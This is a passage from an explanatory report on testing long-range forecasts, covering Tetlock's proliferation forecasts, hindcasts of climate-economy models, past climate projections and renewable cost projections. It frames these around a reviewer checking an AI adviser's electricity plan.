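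These results concern whether outcomes fall within a forecast range as often as the forecast says they will. A range that passes this test may still be too wide to settle a decision, but the results are useful for checking an adviser's confidence. If the adviser's 68 per cent range for growth to 2055 is much narrower than the simple model's, the adviser should have to explain what it knows that can't be learned from 150 years of data.

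### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

Few of these forecasters attached probabilities to their forecasts, and none of the evaluations compared specialists with other educated people answering the same questions. Tetlock and colleagues collected probabilities from both groups, so they could compare them. In 1988 they asked 13 people, four of them specialists, how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they asked 34 people, 11 of them specialists, and added questions about borders and secession, on which nine of the 34 were specialists. They counted people as specialists in 1988 if much of their career had involved nuclear weapons, and in 1997 if they had written on the topic in question. The last of the 25-year forecast periods ended in 2022.

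Over 25 years, nuclear status changed in 5 of 42 cases and borders changed in 9 of 40. Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two baselines, "no change" and how often change actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Question | Specialists | Others | Actual frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
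| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Across all three periods, specialists on nuclear proliferation scored 0.034 and the others 0.057. Both groups were well calibrated, and the specialists' advantage came almost entirely from discrimination. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to changes that happened and 9 per cent to changes that did not, compared with 52 and 13 per cent for the others. When the specialists put a change above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others, so they were not simply predicting change more often.

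Expertise made no difference on borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a gap well within chance. Error also grew about 2.5 times faster with each additional year of forecast length than it did on proliferation, by roughly 0.005 a year compared with 0.002. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the technical requirements for building a bomb are better understood than the political causes of secession. Averaging several forecasters' answers beat the typical individual on both topics, and it helped most on 25-year forecasts.

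The study has serious weaknesses, most of which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. It had very few specialists. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, using the coarse scale that turned most of their answers into zeros. The researchers also picked the countries by hand, looking for topics where change was rare but possible, so their choices partly determined the base rates. Adding Iceland and Fiji, for example, would have lowered the frequency of nuclear proliferation and made "no change" much harder to beat.

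### Whether long-range forecasting is possible

Sceptics doubt that any of this shows skill. They argue that societies resemble the weather, in which differences too small to measure in the starting conditions grow large enough to change the outcome. They add that once events have left their expected course, nobody can tell whether some force will bring them back or push them further away. On this view, a forecaster with a good 25-year record has been lucky. Tetlock himself once wrote that there was no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out beyond "the excruciatingly obvious". Open Philanthropy notes that such statements rested on little data. When Tetlock published his best-known study in 2005, only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due.

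The opposing camp, whom Tetlock and colleagues call meliorists, accept that most distant events are unpredictable. But they expect exceptions where forces pull a system back towards a stable state, or where a quantity changes slowly for reasons that people understand. An engineer can't say when a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. Meliorists think experts can do something similar for nuclear programmes or population.

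Sceptics fairly object that many of the proliferation questions were easy. Anyone who read the newspapers in 1997 could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the specialists kept their advantage when the comparison covered only the countries that did become declared nuclear powers. That alone proves little, because a forecaster who gave every country a high probability would also do well on those. A more persuasive result is that the specialists kept their advantage when Tetlock and colleagues added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which were plausible candidates but never declared a weapon.

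Meliorists can therefore point to one topic on which informed people predicted well 25 years ahead and did better than other educated people, as well as to Albright's figure of 80 per cent for computing and the simple economic models that stayed calibrated for 25 years. Sceptics can reply that expertise did not help with borders, that the simple models failed at fifty years, and that researchers chose the most promising questions. Neither camp had said beforehand what result would change its mind, so both could interpret the results to fit their views.

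For someone judging a particular plan, the type of claim matters more than the general dispute. The scorings are good reason to reject a rule that nothing is predictable beyond five years, and equally good reason to distrust an adviser that is as confident about politics in 2050 as about population.

### From the record to a prior expectation

The reviewer can now go through the claims in the electricity plan and find the nearest evidence for each.

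| Claim | Nearest evidence | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in electricity demand | Lunsford and West: simple models of growth stayed calibrated for 25 years but not for 50 | A range based on the country's past growth, widened a little because 2055 is 29 years away |
| Interest rate | Lunsford and West: "no change" did best | Today's rate, with a range based on past movements |
| Date when the reactors open | Mullins: about a third of energy and technology forecasts came within 30% of the period | One chance in three of falling inside that window, until the reviewer has the dates for past reactors |
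| Cost of storage | Albright: about 80% accuracy where costs were falling steadily, 50% or less elsewhere | More trust if prices have fallen for many years and the cause is still at work |
| Cancellation by a later government | Tetlock and colleagues: specialists had no advantage on borders | How often governments have cancelled similar programmes, with little extra credit for political expertise |
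| Reactors cheaper than solar, wind and storage | None | No figure from the record |

A claim's subject is only a rough guide to its place in the table. Albright attributed the success of computing forecasts to a steady trend with a known cause, and batteries might have one too, even though they are physical objects. The reviewer should look at the price series before deciding. The reviewer should also replace the rate for a broad class with a narrower one as soon as somebody collects it, since the costs of two hundred actual reactors would be far more informative than 32 assorted energy forecasts.

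The last row is empty because none of these researchers scored comparisons between a chosen plan and a rejected one. Mullins's rules excluded causal forecasts.

The figures in the table are also less certain than the number of forecasts suggests, because each set of forecasts was tested against only one course of history. The five changes of nuclear status in Tetlock and colleagues' data came from only three countries. India counted once, and Pakistan and North Korea each counted twice because the researchers had asked about them in both 1988 and 1997. Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year, so the five changes may represent only two separate episodes. Of the nine border changes, three involved Ethiopia, two Russia and two Serbia. Lunsford and West made 78 overlapping 25-year forecasts of economic growth for each country, but only four 25-year periods fit between 1919 and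 2020 without overlapping, and a world war or a depression affected many countries at once.

N forecasts whose errors have correlation ρ carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasts, according to Grimmer and colleagues' formula. Nobody has measured ρ for Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts, but they all depended on the same economy, Cold War and research budgets. If ρ were only 0.1, the hundred forecasts would carry as much information as about nine independent ones, and the 95 per cent margin of error around their 45 per cent success rate would grow from 10 percentage points either way to about 32.

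The same problem weakens the evidence in the dispute over expertise. Tetlock and colleagues imagine how each camp might bet on the size of the specialists' advantage, measured in standard deviations. Sceptics might expect 0, give or take 0.1, and meliorists 0.2, give or take 0.15. The advantage on proliferation was 0.40. If that figure were exact and both bets followed normal curves, it would be about 800 times more likely under the meliorists' bet than under the sceptics'. But the figure rests on few separate events, and if that makes it uncertain by 0.3 either way, the ratio drops below two to one.

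Events that nearly happened could also have changed which forecasters scored better. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent, and the others put it at 13 per cent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score on the war questions of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others, even though their knowledge in 1997 would have been the same.

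A reviewer can allow for all this by weighting the historical rate by the number of independent cases behind it. Suppose the reviewer of an adviser's technology forecasts starts from Kahn and Wiener's success rate of 45 per cent, and the adviser then gets 20 right out of 25 past questions drawn from different countries and periods. The expected success rate rises to only 52 per cent if the reviewer treats the old record as a hundred independent cases, but to 71 per cent if the reviewer treats it as nine.

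## Testing climate-economy models on the past

Suppose the adviser got its two cost estimates, $110 billion for the reactor plan and $120 billion for solar, wind and storage, by running a computer model of the country's energy system. The record of past forecasts shows roughly how often such estimates prove accurate, but not whether this model is reliable. The reviewer can test that with a hindcast.

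Researchers have tested integrated assessment models (IAMs), which link the economy to the climate, against the past. These models are the closest existing example of machine-generated advice about the coming decades. Modellers began building them in the late 1980s, and governments now use them in national strategies and international negotiations (Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation*).

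AI systems have started to work with such models too. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), panels of simulated experts worked out a path for Germany's energy transition from 2025 to 2050 and supplied input figures for modellers. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol designed electricity systems, and the researchers recomputed from stored results whether the designs were physically acceptable. Such a check shows whether a design works inside a model, but not whether the model resembles a real country.

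### Two kinds of model

A benefit-cost IAM is a compact model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the climate damage the cuts would prevent. The best known are DICE, PAGE and FUND. Economists use them to calculate an optimal level of emission cuts and the social cost of carbon, the loss of welfare from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A US government working group relied heavily on these models when it set an official social cost of carbon for judging federal projects. According to Millner and McDermott, that figure could influence billions of dollars of investment.

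Process-based IAMs such as GCAM, MESSAGE and REMIND calculate in detail how energy and land use could change under stated assumptions. The modellers usually set the goal, such as limiting warming to 2°C, and the model calculates the cheapest way to reach it. These models generally leave out the damage from climate change. The United Nations climate panel drew on 411 scenarios from ten such models for its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming.

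A government might use DICE to decide how far to cut emissions and GCAM to decide how to cut them. The electricity model in the example is closer to GCAM, because the government already knows it wants reliable power and is looking for the cheapest way to supply it.

### How to run a hindcast

The tester first chooses a start date. The electricity plan covers the 29 years from 2026 to 2055, so a matching test would start in 1996 and end in 2025. The result from one start date may be lucky or unlucky, so researchers often repeat the test from many. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts from start dates throughout each technology's cost record, usually estimating its model from five yearly changes and then forecasting every later year in the data. The errors of such overlapping forecasts are not independent, so the researchers also ran the same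 analysis on many datasets simulated from their model, which showed how large the errors should be if the model was right.

Next, the tester fits the model using only data from before the start date, adjusting its parameters until its output matches that data. Keeping later knowledge out of the model's design is harder than keeping out later data. Someone who built an energy model in 2020 knew that solar power had become important and probably modelled it in detail, which a modeller in 1996 might not have done. An old version of the model, if one survives, gives a fairer test.

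The tester also has to decide which inputs to set to their true values. An energy model needs figures for population, economic growth, fuel prices and policies. Running it with the true figures shows whether its equations work. But the adviser in 2026 has no true figures for 2055, so the reviewer should also ask for a run with the forecasts people made in 1996. Comparing the two runs shows how much of the error came from the inputs.

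Then the tester runs the model forward and compares its results with the data, region by region and sector by sector. In *Evaluation of integrated assessment model hindcast experiments*, Snyder, Link and Calvin (2017) split the error for each region into two parts with the formula e² = b² + v², where e is the root mean square error, b is the average error over the period, and v is the error that remains after subtracting that average. A model with a large b and a small v follows the ups and downs in the data but is consistently too high or too low. They also averaged b across regions, both with and without its sign. If a model is 10 units too high in one region and 10 too low in another, the average error is 0 with the signs and 10 without them.

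Finally, the tester compares the model with a baseline forecast. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016) uses a skill score, which is 1 minus the model's error divided by the baseline's error. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one only as accurate as the baseline scores 0. In a hindcast from 1960, the world economy grew by 2.8 per cent a year in the first decade of this century, and it actually grew by 2.6 per cent. The baseline was a continuation of the 4.0 per cent growth of the 1950s. The skill score is about 0.9, but because the 1950s were a boom, a baseline with a gradual return to average growth would have been harder to beat.

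### DICE and a century of American growth

Millner and McDermott tested the part of DICE that forecasts economic growth. Growth affects emissions, the size of the damage and the wealth of future generations, so errors in the growth forecast spread through the whole model. DICE also calculates growth from its own equations, whereas PAGE and FUND take it from outside scenarios and so have no growth forecasts of their own to test.

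In DICE, output equals A × F(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity, the general level of technology. Some of each year's output becomes new capital. Productivity keeps rising, but its growth rate declines slowly from an initial value towards a lower one. The modeller has to estimate both the initial growth rate and how fast it declines from history.

Millner and McDermott estimated these numbers from American data for 1870 to 1920 and projected output from 1920 onwards. They gave the model the true figures for labour supply, which nobody could have known in 1920. The model fitted the first fifty years well, and its projection would have looked reasonable at the time, but it substantially underestimated productivity in the second half of the twentieth century. The errors in output were worse, because lower productivity in the model also meant less investment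 and therefore less capital later. Over such periods, small errors in growth lead to large errors in output. If a forecaster expects 2 per cent growth a year and the economy grows by 3 per cent, the forecast of output is 39 per cent too low after fifty years.

An important cause was the jump in productivity growth after the Second World War, of which the data up to 1920 gave no sign. The productivity equation made this worse because it only allows the growth rate to decline, so it could not produce a boom.

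Millner and McDermott then repeated the test from other dates. For every year from 1900 to 1980, they fitted the model to the previous 30 years and forecast the next 30. In most cases, actual growth fell outside the forecast range. They did the same with 50-year periods for every year from 1920 to 1960, and these forecasts did badly before the war and well after it. Anyone who had tested the model only on the most recent 60 years would have thought it more reliable than it was. The 30-year failures matter even for a problem as long-term as climate change, because under common settings of DICE the first 30 years determine half of the social cost of carbon.

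This is good evidence that DICE's forecast ranges were too narrow, but weaker evidence that DICE forecasts growth badly compared with the alternatives. The ranges reflected uncertainty about the fitted numbers but not future shocks such as wars and depressions, so they were likely to be too narrow from the start. Lunsford and West's simple statistical models, by contrast, gave reasonably calibrated ranges for growth 25 years ahead. Millner and McDermott also compared actual growth with the model's own range, not with a baseline forecast. All 81 of the thirty-year forecasts concern one country, and they overlap so heavily that only three could cover separate periods.

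A more sophisticated theory of growth did not solve the problem. Millner and McDermott tested two models that try to explain technological progress instead of assuming a trend, but either could not estimate them from the data or got very unstable predictions. They compare growth theory to natural selection, which explains why species differ but does not predict how they will evolve. Nobody can yet test some other parts of DICE. Its results depend heavily on how fast damage increases at high temperatures, and the world has not warmed enough to provide data on this.

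### Buildings, crops and energy supply

Tests of process-based models have usually covered shorter periods in more detail. In *Model Evaluation and Hindcasting*, Chaturvedi, Kim and colleagues (2013) set GCAM to match American buildings in 1990 and compared its results for 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010 with the data. They found heating easier to model than cooling because demand for heating was close to its limit, while demand for cooling was still growing toward an unknown one. They also concluded that long-term models will probably underestimate services that grow quickly over a short time. The growth of electricity storage in 2026 resembles that of cooling more than heating, so a reviewer should expect the adviser's model to have trouble with it.

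Chaturvedi and colleagues also had difficulty finding data to compare the results with. Statistics show how much electricity buildings use, but the figures for how much heating or cooling people get from it come from other models. The researchers still considered GCAM's long-term insights fairly robust, though a twenty-year test can't establish that.

Snyder and colleagues re-examined a hindcast of land use in GCAM. The hindcast used data from before 1990 to simulate how much land farmers in 14 regions would give to each of nine crops until 2010. World totals were close to the data for most crops, but regional errors were cancelling out. Good world totals are likely in GCAM because it forces world supply to equal world demand in every period, and many regional patterns satisfy that condition. GCAM also tended to get the direction of change wrong, for example by increasing the land for a crop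 where farmers had reduced it.

Snyder and colleagues compared each error with the standard deviation of the observations. If the error is larger, the model fits worse than a flat line at the observed average, although no forecaster could have known that average in advance. In the best of four versions of the hindcast, the results for the United States failed this test for every crop except wheat. With the average error subtracted, they passed for every crop except rice and root crops, so the model's main fault was getting the levels wrong.

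The four versions also show that better inputs don't guarantee better results. Two used the actual crop yields for each year, and two used yields extrapolated from the trend between 1961 and 1990. One version of each pair included the extra demand for corn from American biofuel rules introduced in 2005. The versions with actual yields generally did worse, and the best version combined extrapolated yields with the biofuel rules. Snyder and colleagues suggest that using actual yields unrealistically let the simulated farmers choose what to plant in spring knowing how the autumn harvest would turn out.

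Energy models are harder to test than crop models. A planting decision in GCAM lasts one year, but a power station lasts thirty years or more, so an early mistake remains in the system and later ones add to it. Snyder and colleagues warn that testers need to interpret results for such sectors much more carefully.

Fujimori, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Global energy model hindcasting*, used the AIM/CGE model to simulate the world's energy use from 1981 to 2010. The results were close to the data for electricity, coal and biomass. They were less accurate for oil and gas, perhaps because of an assumption about how demand responds to prices. They also tended to be worse for poor countries than for rich ones. In a companion paper, *Historical Energy Simulation*, Fujimori, Masui and colleagues (2015) found a discrepancy of about 10 per cent in total primary energy. They supplied economic growth,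 population and technological progress in energy as inputs.

The model was most accurate near 2005 and less accurate for earlier years. But 2005 was its base year, the modellers' starting point, so good results near then were to be expected. Because the base year was near the end of the test period, the test shows how well the model's equations connect two periods when the modeller knows the later one, not how well the model would have forecast from 1981.

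In *Using Retrospective Modeling to Inform Choices in Developing Bottom-Up Electricity System Models*, Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte used several versions of one electricity model to simulate the past in 31 European countries and compared the versions' accuracy. This may be the most useful design for the electricity plan. A reviewer could use it to test whether a feature that favours reactors, or one that favours storage, makes the adviser's model more accurate.

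### Why a good fit can mislead, and a bad one too

Several versions of a model can match the past equally well and disagree about the future. Suppose income in the example country rose by 40 per cent over the test period, the price of electricity by 20 per cent and demand by 20 per cent. In one version of the model, demand rises by 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income, and price has no effect. In another, demand rises by 0.75 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income and falls by 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price. Both versions reproduce the 20 per cent rise in demand. But if income and price each rise by 40 per cent by 2055, the first predicts that demand will grow by 20 per cent and the second by 10 per cent. The advice reverses if demand grows by less than 15 per cent, so even a perfect fit to the past would not settle the decision. This happens with real models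 too; Wilson and colleagues cite a test in which several combinations of parameters broadly reproduced the history of energy use in transport.

Errors that cancel in a total can add up in a comparison. A model might get a country's total spending on electricity right by setting the cost of reactors $6 billion too low and that of storage $6 billion too high. The difference in cost between the two plans would then be wrong by $12 billion, more than the reactor plan's whole advantage.

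A good fit also means little if the modellers adjusted the model to the same data. In *Validation of climate mitigation pathways*, Weigmann, Mandaroux and colleagues (2025) compared results from REMIND with recent statistics and with industry and agency outlooks to 2030. They found large deviations for offshore wind, electric cars and carbon storage, and then changed the model. For example, they set a minimum for offshore wind in 2025 based on the capacity that existed in 2023, and raised the estimated cost of transporting and storing a tonne of carbon dioxide from $7.50 to $12. The new version is closer to the data and so a better starting point for projections, but its match with the figures used to adjust it is no evidence that its projections for 2055 are accurate.

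Even a model that passes an honest test on past data may fail in the future, because the causes at work may change. A model that did well while most power stations burned fuel has not been tested on a system that runs on solar power and batteries. Policies based on a model's results can change the relationships it represents. Surprises are also normal in a system with many uncertain parts. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues calculate in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) that with fifteen independent uncertain quantities, there is about an even chance that at least one will be more than two standard deviations from its expected value.

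A bad fit doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong either. If a run from 1996 predicts too little wind power, the error may come from the gas prices used as inputs. Wilson and colleagues add that a slight error in a model's equations can produce a large divergence. Some models also calculate the cheapest path for planners who can foresee the next hundred years. Real governments and companies can't, so they may depart from that path because of their own mistakes.

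### What modellers say the models are for

Many modellers think hindcasts test the wrong thing. Wilson and colleagues write that evaluation does not make IAMs better at predicting the future, because modellers did not design them for that. Modellers use them to explore what would follow from given assumptions, so that policymakers can compare options. Schwanitz (2013), in *Evaluating integrated assessment models of global climate change*, likewise argues that nobody can validate an IAM's forecasting power, and that evaluators should examine whether its explanations are plausible for the model's purpose.

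Wilson and colleagues review six methods of evaluation and recommend combining them.

| Method | What the evaluator does | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | Runs the model over past years and compares it with data | Conditions in the future may differ |
| Near-term observations | Compares projections made years ago with events since then | The models leave out much short-term change |
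| Stylised facts | Checks for broad historical patterns, such as energy use rising with economic growth | It is hard to trace a mismatch to its cause |
| Model hierarchy | Builds a much simpler model of the same system | Simple models suit fewer policy questions |
| Model comparison | Runs several models on the same assumptions | Models with shared parts can share errors |
| Sensitivity analysis | Varies the inputs and sees how the results change | The equations themselves go untested |

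Modellers have run projects to compare their models with one another since the 1970s, but hindcasts, which test a model against past data, remain relatively uncommon. This is a problem for reviewers, because models may agree only because their builders made the same assumption. Simple models can be easier to check against the past. Wilson and colleagues cite SIMPLE, a small model of world agriculture that reproduced trends in cropland, production, yields and prices from 1961 to 2006. Its success lends some support to larger models built on the same ideas.

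Elder and colleagues take the modellers' argument furthest. They hold that energy models cannot justify predictions or recommendations, and that modellers should instead use them to find explanations that other people can test without the model. One of their examples is a 2025 study by Cano Renteria, Schwartz and Jenkins, in whose model reactors worked well with heat storage. The reactor runs steadily and stores heat around midday, when solar power is cheap. A larger turbine then turns the stored heat into extra electricity when demand is high, so the country needs fewer lithium batteries. An engineer can check this reasoning without using the model. The reasoning also suggests a combined plan, which the adviser in the example never compared with the other two.

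Before modellers accept such an explanation, Elder and colleagues want them to try to show that it comes from a bug, their own choice of inputs, the way they represented the system, or a failure to consider alternatives. A reviewer can ask an AI adviser to do the same, and have somebody else repeat the attempt.

Millner and McDermott, by contrast, hold models to a stricter test once governments use their numbers to set policy. The American working group wanted a dollar figure for cost-benefit calculations, and such a figure is useful only if it is roughly right. Varying the inputs or asking experts for better ones cannot show whether it is, because both methods take the model's equations as given. Millner and McDermott therefore want modellers to test every part of a model that can be checked against historical data, and to build models whose parts are testable. For the parts that nobody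 can test, they want governments to use several models with different structures, and decision methods that don't assume the probabilities are known.

Both sides would refuse to let an untested projection settle a decision. But Elder and colleagues acknowledge that governments often want a plain recommendation quickly. An adviser that reports $110 billion against $120 billion has already gone beyond exploring, so its model should still undergo the harder test even if it is called exploratory.

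A hindcast cannot directly measure the difference between the two plans, because no country has followed both. The reviewer can instead test the model's cost forecasts for each technology from several past dates, because many countries have built reactors and some have bought storage. Reactors account for $80 billion of the reactor plan. If the model's forecasts of their cost were typically wrong by 25 per cent, the likely error is $20 billion, twice the plan's supposed advantage of $10 billion. The government could still use the model to understand how reactors, solar power and storage affect one another, but it would have little reason to prefer the reactor plan on cost.

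## How published climate and energy projections compared with events

The people who ran the DICE and GCAM hindcasts already knew how the test period had turned out, whereas no one publishing a projection in 1988 could adjust their equations to the temperatures of 2010. If the builders of the adviser's electricity model published projections ten or twenty years ago, those are more useful to the reviewer than a new hindcast over the same years.

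Old projections usually come from models that nobody uses any more, so a good score is only indirect evidence that the current version is accurate. A projection's errors may also come from wrong inputs, such as emissions or fuel prices, rather than wrong equations, but climate scientists can separate the two.

### Climate projections since 1970

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections with measured global temperatures from the year each was published up to 2017 at the latest. They searched for early papers that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind them, then added the main projections from the first three reports of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel.

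A projection counted as consistent with events if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between projected and measured warming included zero. Ten of the 17 projections met this test. Four projected too much warming, including one by the economist William Nordhaus, who later built the DICE model, and three projected too little.

Hausfather and colleagues then corrected for the models' inputs by comparing how much warming each model produced for a given rise in radiative forcing. Radiative forcing is the change, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses. Future forcing depends on population, technology and politics, which climate modellers can't be expected to predict. The comparison used the formula 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF, where ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the rise in forcing from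 human activity, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a 1.8-watt rise in forcing, but forcing rose by only 1.2 watts and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The projected warming was 50 per cent too high, but the formula gives 1.85°C in both cases because the ratio of warming to forcing is the same. The model's response to forcing was correct, so the whole error came from the forecast of forcing. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with events.

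The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which compares it with a forecast of no change in temperature. A perfect score is 1. Four of the projections show how the correction can change the assessment.

| Projection | Skill as published | Skill after correcting for forcing | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 | Model too responsive, forcing too low |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 | Model not responsive enough |
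| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Response and forcing both close |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 | Forcing too high |

The Hansen projection featured in testimony to the US Congress in 1988 and has been criticised ever since. Scenario B, which its authors thought perhaps the most plausible of their three, overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. Its forcing rose 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. After adjusting for this difference (1.54 divided by 1.27), the model overestimated warming for a given forcing by about 21 per cent, which is within the margin of uncertainty.

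Mitchell's projection had the second-best skill score of the 17 as published, but only because two errors cancelled. Like several others from the 1970s, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, which made the model too responsive because it ignored the heat that the oceans slowly absorb. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. A reviewer who looked only at temperatures would have trusted a flawed model. Correcting the inputs can therefore expose accidental successes as well as excuse failures, and the average skill across all 17 projections was 0.69 both before and after the correction.

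This is good evidence that climate models captured the main cause of warming, but it doesn't amount to 17 separate successes. All the projections are compared with the same temperature record, and three of them come from Hansen's model. Projections also pass more easily over short periods. The projection from the IPCC's 2001 report was checked against only 16 years of data, and its skill could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98. "No change" was a reasonable baseline forecast in the 1970s, when scientists thought the world had recently been cooling, but a continuation of the warming trend would have been harder to beat in the 1990s.

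The correction also requires a stable relationship between the input and the result. It worked poorly for Hansen's Scenario C, in which forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000. Carbon dioxide traps heat the same way whatever governments do, but the relationship between electricity prices and demand can change when people buy electric cars. The good record of physics-based climate projections therefore gives a reviewer little reason to trust an energy model.

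### The cost of solar power, wind and batteries

Energy modellers have a worse record on costs. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) compared projections from 40 studies and more than 150 scenarios, nearly all published since 2020, with market data. By the end of 2023, a large solar farm cost about $500 per kilowatt on average worldwide, less than almost all the studies had projected for that year. The studies' average projections for 2050 ranged from $160 to $630, so some modellers expected solar farms to cost more in 2050 than they did in 2023. Battery systems that can run for four hours cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour, less than most projections for 2030.

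The errors ran in both directions. Nearly all the projected costs of building onshore wind farms were within the range of actual costs, though they fell more slowly than actual costs did. Offshore wind projections were close to what developers were paying. For rooftop solar, the actual average levelised cost, which is the lifetime cost divided by the lifetime output of electricity, was higher than every projection.

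The comparison has weaknesses. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues set many national projections against global average costs, so a projection for an expensive country could look too high without being wrong. They also give both 2021 and 2023 as the base year for their inflation adjustment. But *Plummeting costs of renewables* (Xiao, Junne and colleagues, 2021), an earlier review of about twenty older studies, found the same bias, although two of its authors also worked on the new one. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's revisions are more persuasive, because they compare one organisation's estimates for one country. In 2015 it expected a large solar farm to cost $1,500 per kilowatt in 2050, and by 2024 it had lowered that estimate to $700.

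Most of the studies that explained their method used a learning curve, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage (the learning rate) each time the world's total installed capacity doubles. Three doublings reduce a cost of $100 to $73 at a learning rate of 10 per cent, and to $51 at 20 per cent. A cost projection can therefore be too high because the modeller assumed too low a learning rate, expected too few doublings or started from an old price. The International Energy Agency took its battery costs from a source that applied a 16 per cent learning rate to prices from 2015. That starting price was too high, though Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues don't think the rate was necessarily wrong.

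Old prices can remain in use through several rounds of citation. One European projection published in 2021 took its solar costs from an earlier work, which had taken them from a 2015 report. An AI adviser that relies on published studies could repeat these costs as 2021 figures. The reviewer should trace every important cost back to the year it was measured.

Some price changes had causes that learning curves leave out. According to pv magazine's American edition, a few of the studies tracked the fall in solar prices from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the plunge that followed when the price of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, collapsed.

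The storage figure in the electricity plan now looks doubtful. The adviser expects storage to cost $200 per kilowatt-hour in 2035, twice what Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues report for systems already on the market. At $100, the solar plan would cost $95 billion, $15 billion less than the reactor plan. The adviser might still be right, because some estimates include more costs than others. The American projection for 2050 is also close to $200, partly because it includes land, permits and grid connection. The reviewer should ask what the $200 covers before accepting it or reversing the advice.

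### Thirty years of the World Energy Outlook

The IEA publishes scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025), by Gabriel Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland, checks the editions from 1993 to 2022. In pv magazine, Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer report that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that the IEA greatly underestimated the growth of renewable electricity, especially solar power.

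The accuracy of the demand projections may not show much skill. *Hits and Misses* (Pielke, 2025) describes actual demand as an almost straight line, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic, so simply extending the earlier trend might have worked as well. A projection can also get the total right but its components wrong. Editions from 2006 to 2008 projected an enormous increase in electricity from coal, but by 2010 the IEA had substantially reduced the projected increase.

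How to interpret the IEA's errors depends on the type of scenario. Its outlook scenarios follow from current policies, while its normative scenarios start from a goal, such as the temperature limit in the Paris climate agreement, and describe how the world could reach it. Nuclear output has been lower than in every normative scenario since 2010, but governments may not have adopted the policies the IEA assumed, so this doesn't show that it misjudged reactors. Solar power grew faster than even the normative scenarios projected. Since those scenarios assumed ambitious climate policy, the IEA probably misjudged solar power itself.

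Earlier editions projected roughly steady yearly additions of solar capacity, while actual additions kept growing. Projected costs were too high, which would reduce the amount of solar in any model that minimizes cost. Scenarios based on current policies also left out later subsidies, which helped make panels cheap. The error therefore came partly from the inputs, but Pielke wants research into how much of it was due to policy, technology, economics or the scenarios themselves.

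Lopez, Keiner and Breyer blame other features of the model. They say it includes large batteries but not those in homes and electric cars, and makes too little use of electricity to produce fuels. However, these criticisms concern the net-zero scenario from 2022, whose results for 2050 nobody can check yet. The critics compare the scenario's 15.5 terawatts of solar capacity in 2050 with 63.4 terawatts in a projection from their own university, which shows only that the two models disagree. Their comparison with actual construction is stronger, because yearly additions in the IEA's scenario peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040, and the world had already added 593 gigawatts in 2024.

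Breyer, an author of both this review and the one on costs, has long argued that the world can run entirely on renewable energy. That view may have influenced his explanations for the IEA's error, though it doesn't affect the data on solar capacity.

### The retirement of RCP8.5

Climate scientists need scenarios of future emissions to run their models. The most controversial of these, RCP8.5, appeared in 2011 and is named for its forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. In this scenario, the world by then emits three times as much carbon dioxide and burns five times as much coal. A similar scenario, SSP5-8.5, succeeded it in 2017.

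Projected emissions in scenarios without climate policy have since fallen. *Energy and socioeconomic system transformation through a decade of IPCC-assessed scenarios* (2025) compares such scenarios in the IPCC's fifth and sixth reports and attributes the fall to cheaper low-carbon technology and lower expectations of economic growth.

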